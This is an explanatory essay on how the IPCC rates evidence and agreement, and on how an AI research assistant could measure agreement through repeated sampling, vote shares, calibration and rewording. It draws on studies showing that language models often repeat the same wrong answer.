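# What "agreement" can mean when a single AI system states its confidence

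## How the IPCC builds confidence from evidence and agreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses the science of climate change. It publishes a large Assessment Report roughly every seven years. The scientists who write these reports read the published literature and state what it supports. Some findings rest on decades of measurement and others on a handful of studies, so the scientists attach a rating to the important ones. Typical ratings are "high confidence" and "medium evidence, high agreement".

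An AI research assistant, meaning a program built on a language model that finds studies, reads them and writes up an answer, can easily use the same terms. If a user asks it a scientific question and wants the answer rated in IPCC terms, it might reply "medium evidence, high agreement". The user can check "medium evidence" against the studies in the answer, but it is unclear what to check "high agreement" against. In an IPCC report, agreement means the degree of consensus on a finding across the scientific community (scholars dispute the details), and a team of scientists from that community judges it. The assistant has no such team, and the user can't tell from the wording how it arrived at "high agreement". It may have answered the question ten times and got the same result each time. Its developer may have had it compare answers with another company's model, or count the papers on each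 side. Or it may have done none of these things and written "high agreement" only because the phrase often follows "medium evidence" in the text the model learned from.

Anything the assistant counted as agreement would be a measurable proxy for something that can't be measured. Judging that proxy requires a clear understanding of what the IPCC means by agreement, which is set out in its short, public guidance.

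### Two ratings and a grid

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the procedure in four pages for author teams, the scientists who write an IPCC chapter and assign its ratings.

A team starts with the evidence for a finding, which can include measurements, theory, an understanding of the mechanism, model results and expert judgment. The team rates this evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is generally most robust when it comes in "multiple, consistent independent lines". Independence matters because five papers that reanalyse one dataset are closer to one line of evidence than to five.

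Next the team rates agreement as low, medium or high. The note lists four properties to consider when rating evidence but none for agreement. It includes no procedure for counting papers or surveying scientists, and no threshold between medium and high agreement. The team has to judge agreement from its knowledge of the field, then defend that judgment in what Mastrandrea and colleagues call a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that describes how the team weighed the evidence and agreement behind each key finding.

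The note combines three ratings for evidence and three for agreement into a grid of nine cells. Confidence rises towards the corner where evidence is robust and agreement is high. The cell determines what the team should publish.

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | A confidence level or a quantified uncertainty if possible; otherwise the two ratings | A confidence level or a quantified uncertainty if possible; otherwise the two ratings | A confidence level or a quantified uncertainty |
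| **Medium agreement** | No specific rule | No specific rule | A confidence level or a quantified uncertainty if possible; otherwise the two ratings |
| **Low agreement** | The two ratings only | No specific rule | A confidence level or a quantified uncertainty if possible; otherwise the two ratings |

The lack of a rule for three of the cells looks more like an oversight than a policy, and the sensible reading is that a team assigns a confidence level there when it can. In the cell for "medium evidence, high agreement", a team gives only the pair of ratings if it could not settle on a confidence level. So an assistant that prints only the pair is giving the weaker of the two outputs the IPCC's rules allow there, probably without anyone having intended it.

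Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. There is no table for converting a cell into a level, so two teams could assign different levels to the same cell without breaking any rule, provided that more evidence and more agreement generally go with more confidence. Confidence is the team's overall judgment of how well founded the finding is, and Mastrandrea and colleagues say readers should not interpret it as a probability.

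Under the IPCC's 2005 guidance, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, an annex to the 2010 guidance note, records that the new version kept the confidence terms but dropped the probabilities attached to them. The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies that reviewed the IPCC in 2010, had recommended against using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. The change removed false precision, but it also made the authors harder to check, because "high confidence" no longer implies a success rate that their record can be compared with.

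### Likelihood, and findings with no confidence level

The IPCC expresses probabilities on a separate scale, called likelihood, which author teams use when they can quantify the uncertainty of an outcome from statistics, model runs or a formal survey of experts. "Virtually certain" means a probability of at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90% and "likely" at least 66%. At the other end, "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "unlikely" at most 33%. "About as likely as not" covers the middle, from 33% to 66%. The ranges overlap on purpose, so that anything very likely is also likely, and their boundaries are "fuzzy". If a team has enough information to give a full probability distribution or a narrower range, it should prefer that to these terms.

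A team using the IPCC's likelihood scale must not write "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Someone might answer "50%" about both a coin toss and a question nobody has studied. Under the IPCC's rule, a team would give a likelihood for the coin toss but state that the evidence is poor for the unstudied question.

The choice of scale depends on how much the team knows about the quantity. If the quantity is ambiguous, or if scientists understand the processes behind it poorly or cannot measure them, the team should not assign a confidence level. Instead, it gives its ratings of evidence and agreement and explains what governs the quantity. If the team knows the direction of a change but not its size, or knows the size only to an order of magnitude, it assigns confidence when possible. If it has a range, it should try to assign a likelihood, and if it has a probability or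 a full distribution, it should report that, provided its confidence in the finding is high or very high. It then does not need to state the confidence level.

When evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team publishes only those two ratings, as the grid shows. When evidence and understanding are overwhelming, it may state the finding as fact, with no qualifier. A missing confidence level can therefore mean that the team knew very little, had no serious doubt, or used a likelihood term instead. Even "low confidence" is less common than one might expect, because Mastrandrea and colleagues reserve low and very low confidence for areas of major concern and ask authors to explain why they present such findings.

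### One finding taken through the steps

The physical-science part of the 2021 Sixth Assessment Report calls it "virtually certain" that land will continue to warm more than the ocean surface. The published sentence shows only the last step of the procedure, but a reader can infer much about the earlier steps from the rules.

The IPCC first had to rate the evidence and the agreement. A finding this strong usually starts in the corner of the grid with robust evidence and high agreement. The IPCC then needed high or very high confidence, which the note requires before assigning a likelihood. It did not have to print the confidence level, and the sentence doesn't include one. Finally, it judged the probability to be at least 99%, which is the threshold for "virtually certain".

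Governments approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line. At the approval session in the summer of 2021, the German delegation asked why the authors had qualified the finding instead of stating it as fact. *Uncertainty* (2022), a book chapter on the IPCC's use of such qualifiers, reports their answer that internal variability, the climate's own natural fluctuation, can be high in the near term or at low levels of global warming. They kept the qualifier because there was still a small chance of an exception.

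A neighbouring finding, by contrast, ended up with no confidence level and no likelihood. The authors had written that human influence on warming was "unequivocal". Saudi Arabia objected to the word, and India argued that confidence and likelihood differed between the atmosphere, the ocean and the land. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the working group, replied that this was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed with her. The compromise named the atmosphere, ocean and land in place of the broader "climate system".

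If the evidence for the finding about land and ocean remained robust but a substantial group of climate scientists doubted the result, agreement would be only medium. The team would then assign confidence "when possible". If it could not reach high confidence, it normally could not use "virtually certain", even if every model run pointed the same way. Agreement can therefore change how a finding is worded, although the word "agreement" does not appear in the published sentence. To see how the team rated it, a reader has to consult the traceable account in the chapter. If an AI assistant states a confidence rating without such an account, readers cannot check it.

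### The trouble with groups that talk

The agreement rating describes agreement across the scientific community, but a few people assign it in a meeting, and the meeting itself can influence their judgment. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn author teams that once someone has voiced an opinion, the others tend to drift towards it, and the whole group can end up too sure of it. They add that estimates can stay anchored too closely to earlier values. For example, a team revising a chapter may settle on a number near the previous report's only because it started from that number.

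As a remedy, they suggest that each member write down their own assessment of how uncertain a finding is before the group discusses it. Otherwise, the team may discuss important views inadequately and settle on uncertainty ranges that are too narrow. They also ask teams to notice when the discussion is shifting members' views, and to allow time to review those shifts.

The order matters because it can change how many independent judgments the team has. If ten scientists each write down "high confidence" before anyone has spoken, the team has ten, but it may have only one if a senior colleague speaks first and the other nine nod. The tally is ten out of ten in both cases, so it doesn't show how the team reached it.

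The slips of paper protect members from influencing one another in the meeting, but not from earlier influences they share, such as the same textbooks, datasets or favoured theory. Ten people with the same mistaken picture of the system can each write an honest note without consulting the others, and all ten notes can match. Agreement is good evidence only to the extent that the people who agree could have reached different answers. Mastrandrea and colleagues come close to this point in a separate warning that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that arises from incomplete understanding or from competing ways of conceiving a system.

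### What has changed since 2010

The IPCC wrote its official guidance note on uncertainty for the Fifth Assessment Report and kept it for the Sixth. In 2020 Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both*, pointed out that the framework had not been updated in a decade, despite criticism that IPCC authors had applied it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales were unclear.

The 2010 note still appears to be in force for the Seventh Assessment Report, which is now in preparation. IPCC's *Background material* (2026), written by the steering committee for two IPCC workshops held in Reading, England, in February 2026, cites the note as the basis for confidence statements and reprints the grid. This briefing paper had no formal review, and the Panel has not endorsed it. One aim of the workshops was to recommend how systematic reviews, which search and sift a literature by fixed rules,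 could strengthen IPCC practice, including its uncertainty assessments. In announcing the workshops, IPCC (2026) said that the outcomes would guide those writing the next assessment.

The working papers contain no new guidance note, however. The co-chairs of Working Group I, which covers the physical science, describe weeks of author training in IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2025) and the completion of a first rough draft in IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026). They mention no change to the uncertainty language in either report, but this is weak evidence that there was none, and a revision may have followed the later report, which dates from February 2026. According to that report, the group was also hiring an AI officer, whose tasks would include assessing tools for literature reviews, so software may soon do some of the reading on which IPCC authors base their ratings.

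The most concrete proposal for reform is *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, 2026), which Mastrandrea co-authored. It argues that the framework is hard to apply and often leads to confidence statements based on expert judgment, when a transparent, repeatable process would be better. It proposes basing the ratings on systematic reviews instead. The paper is a preprint with no official standing, and its method covers only quantitative studies of how climate policies have performed. Still, a machine might be able to follow a repeatable procedure, whereas it could hardly repeat a judgment reached in a meeting.

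### Four terms for language models

Measuring anything like agreement in an AI system requires some understanding of how it produces answers. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats. This is called sampling, and each complete answer is a sample. Because the picks are random, the same question can get different answers.

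Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature $T$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at $T = 1$, they have about 94% and 6% at $T = 0.5$, and 67% and 33% at $T = 2$. An operator can thus make a model's answers agree more often by lowering the temperature, without the model having learned anything.

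Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. If a model gives 70% confidence to each of a thousand answers and about 700 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. Researchers could in principle test the IPCC's likelihood terms this way, but not its confidence levels, because those have no percentages.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead measures how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the chance that a random wrong answer is scored as more doubtful than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that gave 99% confidence to all its right answers and 98% to all its wrong ones would have a perfect AUROC, but if half its answers were wrong, its calibration would be very poor.

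## Whose agreement the IPCC means

If two people call agreement on a finding "high", one may mean that most climate scientists accept it and the other that most published studies support it. The IPCC's guidance note doesn't define the term or specify which of these author teams should rate.

A 2011 commentary by Mastrandrea and several others who wrote the note defines agreement as a measure of consensus "across the scientific community" on a topic, "and not just across an author team". So if all fifteen members of a team accept a finding but know that the field is split over it, they should rate agreement as low.

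The commentary adds that agreement indicates, for example, how far a finding follows from established, competing or speculative explanations. A finding that follows from well-tested physics would rate higher than one that depends on a recently proposed mechanism. The commentary also distinguishes agreement from consistency, which is one of the properties of evidence. Three small studies with the same design flaw can give consistent evidence while most of the field stays unconvinced because the studies are poor. According to the commentary, whether consistent evidence goes with high agreement depends on things like the amount and quality of the evidence.

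These remarks do not fit together well. Consensus is a fact about people, whereas "established" and "speculative" describe explanations. The team has already rated the amount and quality of the evidence under another heading. In *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy on the IPCC's framework, Harris (2021) interprets the remark about consistency as giving agreement "a rather different meaning" from consensus.

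The ambiguity matters more in some IPCC reports than in others. In the Fifth Assessment Report, the summary on physical science always gives an overall confidence level. The working groups on climate impacts and on cutting emissions often print the two underlying ratings instead, as Harris notes, so their readers have to interpret the words "high agreement".

### Robust evidence with low agreement

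The IPCC's grid has a cell for findings with robust evidence and low agreement. Wüthrich (2016), in *Conceptualizing uncertainty*, argued that the framework makes untenable assumptions about how to combine evidence, and this cell is one of the things he criticized. If scientists base their judgments on the evidence, and the evidence for a finding is robust, most of them should accept it, so it is hard to see why agreement would be low.

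Harris, who takes up this objection, finds the opposite case, strong agreement on limited evidence, just as odd. Something other than the evidence must then be producing the consensus, and she thinks this should worry a reader. The 2011 commentary treats the same situation as mildly reassuring, saying that high agreement may allow a team to assign a confidence level even when evidence is limited.

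Theory counts as evidence under the IPCC's rules, so a case where experts agree because of theory doesn't justify the limited-evidence cell. Suppose nobody has measured the winter temperature at the bottom of a certain deep, ice-covered lake. Anyone who studies lakes would still expect about 4°C, because fresh water is densest at that temperature and sinks. Agreement is high without measurements, but a team following the IPCC's rules shouldn't call the evidence limited, so the example supports Harris.

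The other cell, robust evidence with low agreement, is easier to defend. A new satellite record might settle a question before half the field has read the papers, and agreement might stay low for a year or two. That low agreement would mostly reflect the time scientists take to read the papers, so it would give little reason to doubt the finding.

### What author teams actually count

In *"Agreement" in the IPCC Confidence measure*, Staley and Rehg (2016) examined how author teams rated agreement in the Fifth Assessment Report. They found that in most cases the rating tracked how far the conclusions of the relevant publications matched the finding. They note that a poll of the relevant scientists would be the most direct evidence of consensus, but they knew of no such poll in the report, and neither did Harris, who discusses their work.

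The IPCC defines agreement in terms of scientists, but its authors mostly infer it from papers, so their measure is already a proxy. Staley and Rehg identify two assumptions that could justify the substitution. Either the teams behind the cited papers make up practically the whole community competent to judge the claim, or their views represent the best opinion in that community. Both assumptions can fail. Suppose that two research groups have published eight papers supporting a claim, and that forty other specialists have read the papers, doubt the method and have written nothing about it. A count of papers would show eight in support and none against, but a poll might find that most of the field is unpersuaded.

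Holding an AI research assistant to a stricter standard than the IPCC meets would be unfair. An assistant that counts papers on each side of a question does roughly what Staley and Rehg found author teams doing. But team members also attend the conferences and review the manuscripts, so they may know about the forty doubters, whom an assistant that reads only published work will usually miss.

Interviews suggest that IPCC authors are unsure about the framework's vocabulary. Janzwood interviewed twelve authors from four chapters of two special reports, along with two members of the IPCC Bureau, the organisation's elected leadership. According to the passage that Harris quotes, "most authors agreed that the confidence/likelihood distinction was confusing". The sample is small and consists of people who answered an invitation, so it may over-represent those with complaints. The finding concerns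 confidence and likelihood, not agreement. But the guidance note describes those two terms at some length and leaves "agreement" undefined, so authors are unlikely to read "agreement" more uniformly.

Even an experienced author can read the guidance in a way that conflicts with it. Jones, a lead author on three successive assessment reports, wrote in 2011 that confidence is "epistemological" and likelihood "ontological". Harris takes him to mean that a likelihood describes the world, while a confidence level describes how sure the authors are of their description. She objects that, under the note, authors should also obtain subjective probabilities from experts where practical, and these are degrees of belief. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, adds that many of the note's authors have since described confidence as a measure of how well scientists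 understand the subject. He reports that no proposal for clearer rules has won enough support to replace current practice.

### One judgment counted twice

Harris presents these difficulties as a dilemma. If agreement means consensus among scientists, it depends on the evidence, and it is unclear how a team should combine agreement and evidence into one level of confidence. If it means consistency and other qualities of the evidence, it duplicates the evidence rating. Inferring consensus from publications doesn't help, because those publications are part of the evidence.

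She considers but rejects a repair in which the evidence rating would cover only the amount of evidence, and agreement would cover how far scientists think that evidence supports the finding. One rating could then be high and the other low without paradox, since a large literature can leave a field divided. She rejects the repair because it would use consensus as a substitute for the quality, consistency and independence of the evidence, which the team ought to assess openly. She thinks confidence should depend only on the evaluation of the evidence. Experts' judgment has a role in that evaluation, and the IPCC should spell out what that role is.

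An AI assistant can easily make the same mistake. Suppose it reads twelve abstracts, ten of which support a claim. It rates the evidence "medium" because ten of the twelve concur, then rates agreement "high" for the same reason. Its answer appears to rest on two assessments when the assistant has made only one.

Harris concedes that experts can explain the same evidence differently, and the best reply to her starts there. She would have the team record this when it evaluates the evidence. But the team is a small group, and it may have taken a side. For example, if a river's flow has fallen for thirty years, half the hydrologists who know the data might blame lower rainfall, while the other half blame farms that draw more water. A team mostly from the first group might honestly rate the evidence for the rainfall explanation as robust. If it must also rate agreement across the community, it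 has to report that half the field disagrees, even if it is sure they are wrong. A water planner would want to know this, because a plan that works only if rainfall is the cause is riskier than the evidence rating alone suggests.

Readers also form an impression of consensus even without a rating. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* suggests that the IPCC's negative terms for low-probability outcomes, such as "unlikely", may lead readers to doubt the evidence and the consensus behind a statement. It recommends positive wording for comparable probabilities. If readers infer agreement from a word meant only to convey probability, there is a case for stating the level of agreement directly.

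So Harris seems right that agreement shouldn't raise confidence a second time when it merely reflects evidence the team has already rated, but too strict about what to publish. Such agreement can still be worth reporting, mainly when it is low, because readers can't otherwise tell that competent people have weighed the same studies and reached a different view.

### When agreement supports a claim

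The likelihood ratio gives a way to work out how much a case of agreement is worth. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same observation if the claim is false. (The name comes from statistics and has nothing to do with the IPCC's likelihood scale.) A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves things as they were. To use it, one multiplies the odds on the claim by the ratio:

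$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

Suppose an expert endorses a certain kind of claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. One endorsement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9/0.3 = 3. If the odds were even (a 50% chance), they become 3 to 1 (75%).

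Suppose five such experts all endorse the claim. If they judged independently, the probabilities multiply, so all five would endorse a true claim with probability $0.9^5$, about 0.59, and a false one with probability $0.3^5$, about 0.0024. The ratio is $3^5 = 243$, which raises a 50% probability that the claim is true to 99.6%.

If all five experts are repeating one study, their endorsements count as one judgment. The study supports the claim with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, and the experts repeat its result either way. Together, their five endorsements have a likelihood ratio of 3, so they raise a 50% probability only to 75%.

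We often don't know which case applies. The table shows what happens if, before anyone answers, there is some chance that all five will repeat the same study, and they otherwise judge independently.

| Chance that all five repeat one study | Likelihood ratio of five endorsements | Chance that the claim is true, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 243 | 99.6% |
| 10% | about 19 | 95% |
| 50% | about 5 | 83% |
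| 100% | 3 | 75% |

A 10% chance of copying cuts the ratio by more than 90%. Five independent experts would almost never all endorse a false claim, so if five experts do endorse one, copying is by far the most likely explanation. Even many matching answers are therefore weak evidence when nobody has checked where they came from.

The calculation requires experts to be independent only in the sense that, once we know whether the claim is true, knowing one expert's answer doesn't help predict another's. Good experts can meet this condition and still tend to agree, because they are responding to the same facts. A shared dataset with an error in it breaks the condition. Harris warns that people often overrate agreement because they think agreement on a false claim would be a remarkable coincidence, and argues that this intuition is misleading when it is models that agree.

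Dissent is also evidence. With independent experts, each refusal to endorse has a ratio of 0.1/0.7, or one-seventh. Four endorsements and one refusal therefore give 81/7, or about 12, compared with 243 for five endorsements. Three endorsements and two refusals give 27/49, or about 0.55, so a majority in favour is evidence against the claim. This happens because these experts endorse true claims nine times out of ten, and two refusals out of five are more than one would expect if the claim were true. A rule that turned "most of them agree" into "medium agreement" and then raised confidence would raise it here when it should fall.

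The same arithmetic quantifies Harris's complaint. A reader who has already counted the study as evidence has multiplied the odds by 3. Learning that five experts repeat the study's conclusion should leave the odds unchanged, because it adds no evidence. If the reader multiplies by 3 again for "agreement", the odds rise by a factor of 9 in total, and an even chance becomes 90% when it should be 75%.

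Independence alone does not make agreement count as evidence. If five laboratories test river water for traces of a chemical, each with its own samples and staff but with instruments too coarse to detect it, all five will report finding none, whether or not the chemical is there. Their reports are independent, but each has a likelihood ratio of 1, so their combined ratio is also 1.

### Three questions for any proxy

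These calculations used invented probabilities, and nobody knows the exact values for a real question. The calculations still show what to ask about anything offered as "agreement", whether it comes from scientists, papers or language models.

1. Who or what is agreeing? The IPCC's definition refers to scientists, its author teams mostly look at publications, and an AI assistant might be comparing ten of its own answers. "Nine of ten answers from one model matched" tells a user much more than "high agreement".

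2. How independent are they? Ten papers may share a dataset, and two models may have learned from much of the same text. If one of them is wrong, the useful thing to know is how often the others are wrong with it.

3. Would they still agree if the claim were false? One can rarely find this out for the claim at hand, but one can test the proxy on questions with known answers and count how often everything agreed on a wrong one.

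## Asking one model the same question many times

The easiest form of agreement for an AI assistant to count is agreement among its own repeated answers. Software sends the model the same question twenty times, without showing it the earlier answers, and counts how many answers match. Self-consistency is the degree to which they match. Researchers first used it to get better answers, and later to judge how far to trust them.

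### Voting for a better answer

The method comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). At the time, people often used chain-of-thought prompting to get language models to solve word problems. They put worked examples in the prompt, and the model wrote out its reasoning before the answer. The software usually took the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding and gives one answer per question. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 chains of reasoning for each question and took the most common final answer.

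In one example from Wang and colleagues, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. With greedy decoding, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In two sampled chains, it reached the right answer, 25. It subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 in one, and in the other it placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that sound reasoning tends to lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to various wrong ones.

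If $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are the final answers of $m$ samples, the method returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when sample $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. In words, it counts the votes and picks the winner.

Voting across samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of grade-school maths problems, and from 35.8% to 48.3% on a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. Gains on commonsense questions were smaller, for example from 75.3% to 81.6%. Most of the benefit came from the first five or ten samples. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to that chain of reasoning, but this did no better than a plain count, because the model gave good and bad chains nearly the same probability.

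Voting may add little to newer models, which write out long reasoning by default. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight such models on the American law-school entrance exam and found that voting over five samples had no meaningful effect. The best of them already got 97–99% of 1,037 practice questions right.

### The vote share as a confidence score

Wang and colleagues also noticed that the more samples agreed with the winning answer, the more often it was right. They suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure. The resulting score is the vote share:

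$$\text{vote share} = \frac{\text{number of samples that give the most common answer}}{\text{number of samples}}$$

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses a close variant, the fraction of 20 samples that match the greedy answer. The two scores differ only when the greedy answer isn't the most common one.

Suppose a user asks in which decade a certain dam opened. Of 20 samples, 17 give the 1930s, two the 1920s and one the 1940s, so the vote share is 17/20 = 0.85. Another 20 samples might give 16 or 18 matches, and the standard error measures this wobble:

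$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{20}} \approx 0.08$$

A 95% Wilson confidence interval, which suits small samples better than adding and subtracting two standard errors, runs from about 0.64 to 0.95. If all 20 samples had matched, the formula would give a standard error of zero, which is misleading because a model that gives some other answer 14% of the time will still produce 20 matches in a row about one time in twenty.

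With 500 samples the standard error falls to about 0.016, but this is only the error in estimating how often this model, with this wording and these settings, answers "the 1930s". If the dam opened in 1941 and the model learned a wrong date, 500 samples will precisely measure how often it gives the wrong date.

The standard error is calculated as if the samples were independent, and they are in the way that tosses of the same biased coin are. But they lack the kind of independence that makes agreement among experts strong evidence. Even if we know the dam opened in 1941, getting "the 1930s" in the first sample makes the same answer more likely in the second.

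So how well does the vote share match the chance of being right? A common measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the fraction of answers that were right. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{fraction right}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\bigr|$$

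An error of 0.2 means the confidence is off by 20 percentage points on average. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) measured this error for the vote share with ten samples per question. They gave the smaller models trivia questions and the larger ones SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models.

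| Model | Questions | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Trivia | 0.065 | 0.808 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Trivia | 0.233 | 0.780 |
| Qwen3-8B | Trivia | 0.236 | 0.785 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Trivia | 0.303 | 0.713 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SimpleQA | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 0.220 | 0.750 |

The vote share predicted whether an answer was right better than guessing, which would give an AUROC of 0.5. It was also much better calibrated than the large models' own assessments of whether their answers were right, which had a calibration error of 0.547 for GPT-4.1. But one small model's calibration error was nearly five times another's on the same trivia questions, so there is no general rule for converting a vote share of 0.85 into a probability of being right. Wang and Stengel-Eskin increased the number of samples from ten to 100 with Qwen3-8B, but the calibration hardly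 improved.

Ni and colleagues also found in other models that the vote share tracks accuracy closely but is generally too high. They train an add-on to predict the vote share from a single reading of the question, then correct the prediction using questions whose answers people have checked. With 1,000 checked questions, this method came within about 2% of the performance they got from more than 560,000. A developer can therefore make this kind of score much better calibrated with relatively few checked questions, but only by using correct answers from outside the model.

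### Answers that are wrong every time

A calibration error averages over many questions, so it doesn't show which mistakes the vote share misses. The worst case is a consistent error, a wrong answer that one model gives again and again. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, count a wrong answer as consistent only if the greedy answer and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning.

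Tan and colleagues applied this test to nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training), on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary from sample to sample, but the number of consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. As models get larger, repeated sampling therefore fails to reveal a growing share of their errors. Tan and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training text, or biases from the later stage in which developers train a model on example answers.

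The pattern also appears between models of similar size. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) asked three models questions about financial documents and drew eight extra samples for each answer. Qwen3-8B was the most accurate, with 69.9% right, but 19% of its answers were unanimous and wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, the least accurate at 60.1%, the figure was only 5%. Nearly two-thirds of Qwen's errors were unanimous, compared with about one in eight of Llama's. On a second set of questions, where all three models did better, unanimous errors made up 4–7% of answers.

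Difficulty matters even more in medicine. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), when eight candidate answers agreed, the shared answer was wrong 13.4%, 17.7% and 22.3% of the time on three medical tests. On MedXpertQA, a test of expert-level questions, it was wrong 79% of the time. An assistant that reported "all eight answers agreed" would describe an answer that is probably right and one that is probably wrong in the same way. The user would need to know which test their question resembles, and a new research question may well be closer to MedXpertQA.

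Eight matching samples are weak evidence of consistency, though. A model that gives other answers 31% of the time will still produce eight matching samples about once in twenty tries, so a larger sample might have included different answers for some of these errors. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used 50 samples per question. He analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate computer-science course had collected, mostly to compare versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One of the tests was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

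The full-size GPT-4.1 reached a vote share of 0.8 or more on 77% of these results. Its accuracy was 48% overall and 52% where agreement was high, so high agreement multiplied the odds of a right answer by only about 1.2 (the likelihood ratio). The smaller GPT-4.1 mini answered the same questions less consistently, but its accuracy rose from 52% overall to 64% where agreement was high, a ratio of about 1.6.

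GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the students' prompts for it didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, so the 48% isn't a reliable estimate for current models. The students also didn't record the exact model versions. Ding reran 48 of the questions with fixed versions and again found more agreement at equal accuracy, although the differences in calibration were not statistically significant.

Stronger models make fewer consistent errors on a test they have nearly mastered. GPT-5 got 98.8% of Ku's practice questions right, so at most 1.2% of its answers could be consistent errors. But Tan and colleagues' results suggest that as the error rate falls, the vote share becomes less useful for finding the errors that are left.

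### Changing the spread without new evidence

An operator can raise or lower a vote share just by changing the temperature. Suppose a model picks between three one-token answers, A, B and C, with probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15% at a temperature of 1. A's probability rises to about 81% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 47% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, A's share approaches 100%.

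A wins at all of these settings, which helps explain why Wang and colleagues found that changes in temperature had little effect on the accuracy of voting. The winner can stay the same while the size of its majority depends largely on the settings. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, *Confidently Wrong* used 0.7 and Ding used 1.0, so a vote share of 0.9 doesn't mean quite the same thing in the three studies.

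Training can have a similar effect. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model to produce more of the preferred kind. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its usual mathematical idealisation, training changes the probability of an answer $a$ to

$$p_{\text{new}}(a) \propto p_{\text{old}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta},$$

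where $r(a)$ is the reward that the answer earns and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If a model splits 60–40 between two answers and the first earns a reward higher by $2\beta$, the odds on the first are multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.4. They rise from 1.5 to about 11, and its expected vote share rises from 60% to 92%.

Whether this makes the vote share more or less informative depends on why people preferred the answer. If they looked up the facts, the higher share reflects what they found, but if they liked a clear and assured tone, the model has become more consistent without learning anything about the question. Ding suggests that this kind of training could explain the high agreement he saw in GPT-4.1, and cites a loss of calibration that OpenAI reported in 2023, but he didn't test the explanation.

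### Asking in other words

Repeated sampling keeps the wording fixed, so it can't show whether the answer depends on the wording. Kim, Gal and colleagues tested this in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), using short factual questions and two mid-size models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When a model got a question wrong, they checked whether any paraphrases, different instructions or different sampling settings produced the right answer. The paraphrases kept the meaning and added no hints.

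With ten paraphrases, 62% of the wrong answers were curable in this sense. In another 36%, the model was wrong on every wording and never expressed uncertainty. In the remaining 2%, it was also never right but expressed uncertainty at least once. The 36% is an upper limit, because trying more wordings can only lower it.

A question counts as "cured" if even one rewording gets the right answer. For the median cured question, only 17% of the rewordings did so with Gemma and 13% with Llama. A vote across rewordings would usually still pick a wrong answer, and a user who doesn't already know the truth can't tell which wording to trust. The result does suggest that the model has the relevant information in some form, which might make a lookup unnecessary if there were a way to pick out the right response.

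A model can be wrong under every wording of a question without repeating the same error. It might give a different wrong date for the dam each time, and the low vote share would then serve as a warning. A model might also give the same wrong date in all 20 samples of one wording but the right date when the question names the river. Rewording is therefore a useful extra test of an answer that has already passed repeated sampling.

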